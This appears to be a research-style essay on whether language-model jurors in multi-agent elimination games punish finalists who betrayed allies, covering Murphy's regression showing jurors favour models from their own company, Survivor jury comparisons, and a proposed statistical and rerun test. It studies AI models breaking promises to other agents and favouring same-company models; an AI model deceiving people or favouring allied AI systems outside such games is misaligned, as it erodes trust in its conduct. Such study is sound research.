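The jury's penalty for betrayal is visible only when each model's finals with a betrayal are compared with its finals without one. When all 200 finals are pooled, betrayers seem to do slightly better, and a chart with one point per model would show the more treacherous model winning more finals.

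Betrayers also choose their opponents. In the earlier three-player example, Ben drops Ana because he has a 0.6 chance of beating Cal in the final, before any jury penalty. With a penalty of 0.1, he wins half of those finals. Someone who counted the results without knowing that Cal was the weaker player would conclude that jurors didn't care about the betrayal. Loyal finalists may instead face stronger opponents, who brought them to the final because they were easy to beat.

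Sometimes both finalists have betrayed an ally. When a bloc of three breaks up by a 2–1 vote, the two voters in the majority go to the final. If all three had promised to spare one another until the end, a betrayer is certain to win. PXBB's victory in *Agent Island* is hard to interpret because both finalists had voted against ZJLW.

Finals between two betrayers can dominate a simple count of betrayers' wins, because a betrayer wins whatever the jury prefers. In a hypothetical set of 100 finals, 60 have two betrayers, 30 have one and 10 have none. If the jury dislikes betrayal so strongly that a lone betrayer wins only 9 of the 30, betrayers still win 69 of the 100 games.

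### What jurors know about a betrayal

Jurors can punish a betrayal only if they know about it. In the Elimination Game, an ally who received a private promise knows about it, but the other five jurors may not. Because the ballot is secret, even the ally may have to work out who broke the promise.

If a finalist has information about its opponent's betrayal of an ally, it can share it with the other jurors. But if both finalists voted against the ally, an accusation may also draw attention to the accuser's own vote. A joint betrayal may therefore get less attention in the final than one by a single finalist.

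Jurors could also forget the promises that finalists broke. In *Agent Island*, each player updates its memory of the game after every round, even after being eliminated. If a juror's memory leaves out an old promise, the juror may not penalize a finalist for breaking it. Jurors are probably more likely to forget a promise made in the first round than one made just before the final.

Murphy and lechmazur don't describe any stage where jurors talk to one another before voting, so an angry ally can't easily turn the other jurors against a finalist. If language models do punish betrayal, most of the penalty probably comes from the betrayed ally's own vote, unless the other finalist brings up the betrayal.

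### Jurors favour models from their own company

Murphy's analysis of jury votes in *Agent Island* is the most detailed statistical evidence on what these jurors respond to, although it doesn't include betrayal. It covers only finals between models from different companies. Each observation pairs a juror $i$ with a finalist $j$, and Murphy estimated

$$y_{ij} = \alpha_{c(j)} + \beta s_{ij} + \varepsilon_{ij}.$$

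Here $y_{ij}$ is 1 if juror $i$ voted for finalist $j$, and $s_{ij}$ is 1 if they come from the same company; each is 0 otherwise. The term $\alpha_{c(j)}$ is the support that finalists from company $c(j)$ get from other companies' jurors, $\beta$ is the extra support from their own company's jurors, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is everything else.

Murphy estimated $\beta$ at 8.3 percentage points from 3,601 observations, with a 95% interval from 4.7 to 11.8. The number of ballots is unclear, because one observation per finalist on each ballot should give an even total. A second calculation allowed the extra support to differ between companies. The baseline column below comes from the first calculation, and the last two columns from the second.

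| Finalist's company | Support from other companies' jurors | Extra support from its own company's jurors, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 61.1% | 15.7 | 10.2 to 21.3 |
| Anthropic | 49.8% | 3.7 | −1.7 to 9.1 |
| Google | 41.0% | 10.4 | −3.0 to 23.7 |
| xAI | 40.8% | 7.5 | −2.1 to 17.1 |
| Others | 44.8% | 3.8 | −6.7 to 14.3 |

Only OpenAI's figure is clearly above zero. Murphy also lists Google and xAI among the companies where the effect is concentrated, but their intervals include zero.

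A juror's preference for finalists from its own company has a small effect compared with the loss of an ally. On an otherwise evenly divided jury of five, one juror with an extra 8.3 points of support raises a finalist's chance of winning by 3.1 points, while a juror who is certain to vote against the finalist lowers it by 18.8. The effect of the preference grows when several jurors come from the same company. Two OpenAI jurors with the larger preference would raise an OpenAI finalist's chance from 50% to 61.8%. Eleven of the 49 models came from OpenAI, so such juries can't have been rare.

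Since the players had random labels, jurors didn't simply vote for a familiar name. They may like arguments similar to the ones they would make themselves. Or models from the same company may form alliances more often, in which case some of the extra votes come from former allies. Murphy's calculation doesn't separate these explanations.

The differences in baseline support are even larger. Jurors from other companies were about 20 points more likely to vote for an OpenAI finalist than for one from Google or xAI. OpenAI's models may have made better speeches, played better games, or broken fewer promises. Unless a study of betrayal accounts for these differences, a company's general popularity could look like a reward for loyalty.

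### How human juries treat betrayal

Human juries on *Survivor* have punished betrayal in some seasons and rewarded it in others. In the first American season, Susan Hawk cast the deciding vote against the ally who had eliminated her. In *The Evolution of Survivor Gameplay Norms*, Dannenberg (2020) compares three later seasons and argues that juries became more tolerant of deception.

In the eighth season, Rob Mariano made a deal with Lex van den Berghe to protect Mariano's partner, Amber Brkich, and later betrayed van den Berghe. Van den Berghe confronted Mariano in front of the jury, and another juror, Alicia Calloway, supported the criticism. Brkich won. Dannenberg calls her more ethical than Mariano but complicit in many of his plots, so the jury wasn't simply choosing between a betrayer and a loyal player.

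Russell Hantz reached the final of the twentieth season of Survivor through manipulation and told the jurors to respect his game, but none of them voted for him. The season had begun with a team of "heroes" and a team of "villains", and all five heroes on the jury voted for Sandra Diaz-Twine, whom Dannenberg describes as the least villainous of the three finalists. A jury with fewer heroes might have judged Hantz less harshly.

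The twenty-eighth season comes closest to a final with exactly one betrayer. Tony Vlachos had betrayed many allies, while Yung "Woo" Hwang had been very loyal. At the last elimination vote, Hwang could have removed Vlachos but chose to take him to the final, where Vlachos won.

Dannenberg picked these seasons because they illustrated a change in the show's norms, so we can't use the results to estimate how often betrayers win. The study is qualitative and includes no count of betrayals.

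Betrayal may hurt players in later seasons, which a count of jury votes would miss. Richard Hatch and Rob Cesternino, both known for deceiving people in earlier seasons, left early when they returned for the eighth. Dannenberg attributes this to their past deception and the threat they posed. Language models with random labels and no memory of earlier games don't face this problem, so they may have less reason than human players to protect a reputation.

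Human jurors also respond to more than the finalists' conduct. *Surviving Racism and Sexism*, by O'Mara Kunz and colleagues, studied 731 contestants over 40 seasons and found that women were less likely to win than men. According to the Association for Psychological Science's summary, *The Tribe Has Spoken*, neither race nor gender seemed to affect a player's chance of reaching the final once the teams had merged, but bias returned in the jury vote. A study that ignored gender might attribute some of its effect to how the finalists had played.

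*Dynamic Competition Networks* (2018) uses voting records from *Survivor* and a similar show, *Big Brother*, to draw networks in which each vote links two players. In the five seasons it describes in detail, the winners received few votes and had close links to the rest of the network. Juries might favor players with few enemies, but players who receive few votes are also more likely to reach the final. The networks also don't record whether a vote broke a promise.

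### A test that would separate the explanations

The clearest test would use finals in which exactly one finalist had betrayed an ally. Researchers would look for promises in the private messages, then check the votes to see whether the finalists kept them. They should do both without knowing who won, because knowing that a finalist lost could lead them to mistake a vague agreement for a firm promise. They should put promises with exceptions, such as those in *Agent Island*'s sample game, in a separate group.

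The next step is to compare jurors whom the finalist had promised to spare with jurors it voted against without such a promise. Both groups may penalize the finalist for voting against them, but only the first can also penalize it for breaking a promise. If both groups oppose the finalist at the same rate, the broken promise made no difference to their jury votes.

One way to combine these comparisons is to estimate the probability $q$ that a juror votes for the betrayer:

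$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q}=a_b-a_o+\theta+\gamma B+\delta V+\rho S.$$

The terms have the following meanings:

- $a_b$ and $a_o$ are the general appeal to juries of the betrayer's model and of its opponent's model.
- $\theta$ is the effect of having betrayed anyone, on jurors who weren't the victim.
- $B$ is 1 if this juror was the betrayed ally, and $\gamma$ is the additional effect on that juror.
- $V$ is 1 if only the betrayer had voted against this juror, −1 if only the opponent had, and 0 otherwise.
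- $S$ is 1 if the juror shares a company with the betrayer, −1 if it shares one with the opponent, and 0 otherwise.

Estimating the effect of betrayal is like estimating home advantage in football. A strong team wins often both at home and away, so measuring the advantage requires comparing its home and away results. Similarly, the same model should appear in some finals as the betrayer and in others as the loyal finalist. If $\theta$ is near zero and $\gamma$ is clearly negative, a betrayer loses roughly the victim's vote. If $\theta$ is negative too, the betrayer also loses support among the other jurors, and many more pacts would hold when models are tempted to switch opponents.

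Murphy's existing skill scores would be a poor measure of $a_b$ and $a_o$. They are based on who won the whole game, so they mix survival with appeal to the jury. They could also hide part of the penalty for betrayal, because a model that often betrays allies and loses finals as a result already has a lower score. Estimating appeal from the jury votes would avoid both problems.

Researchers could start with the public logs from *Agent Island*, which contain private messages, votes and the jurors' written reasons. Suppose 200 of the 999 games had exactly one betrayer and one betrayed juror. The standard error on the victims' average support for the betrayer would be about 3.5 percentage points. The difference between the victims and the 800 other jurors in those games would have a standard error of about 4 points, before accounting for jurors in the same game hearing the same speeches. With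 that sample, researchers could detect a large penalty for betrayal but not a small one. If there were only 50 such games, the standard errors would double.

Researchers could run a similar test on human juries. *jury_votes*, a public table for the statistics program R, records each juror's choice among the finalists and gives players the same identifier across seasons. Researchers could combine it with voting records and the fan-made lists of alliances that *Dynamic Competition Networks* used. Forty seasons with seven to ten jurors each would include only 280 to 400 jurors, and many of those seasons would have either two betrayers in the final or none. The lists also can't show what players promised each other off camera.

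Even a careful comparison of past games can't fully correct for players choosing when to betray. A model may break a promise only when it expects the jury to forgive it, which would make the penalty for betrayal look smaller than it is. Kimi's unanimous win after voting out GPT doesn't help measure that penalty, because the jurors probably had no record of the promises.

With language models, researchers can change the game's history and rerun the jury vote. They could take a final with one betrayer and make two versions of the victim's record, one with the promise and one in which the two players only talked. The rest of the record, including the vote that removed the victim, would stay the same. The finalists would write new speeches in both versions, because an old speech might mention the missing promise. Running each version many times would directly estimate how much the broken promise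 lowers the victim's support for the betrayer.

A third version could reveal the promise to the whole jury. If the other jurors then turned against the betrayer, that would show secrecy had been protecting it. Each rerun needs only two speeches and a handful of ballots, so it would take much less compute than a whole game.
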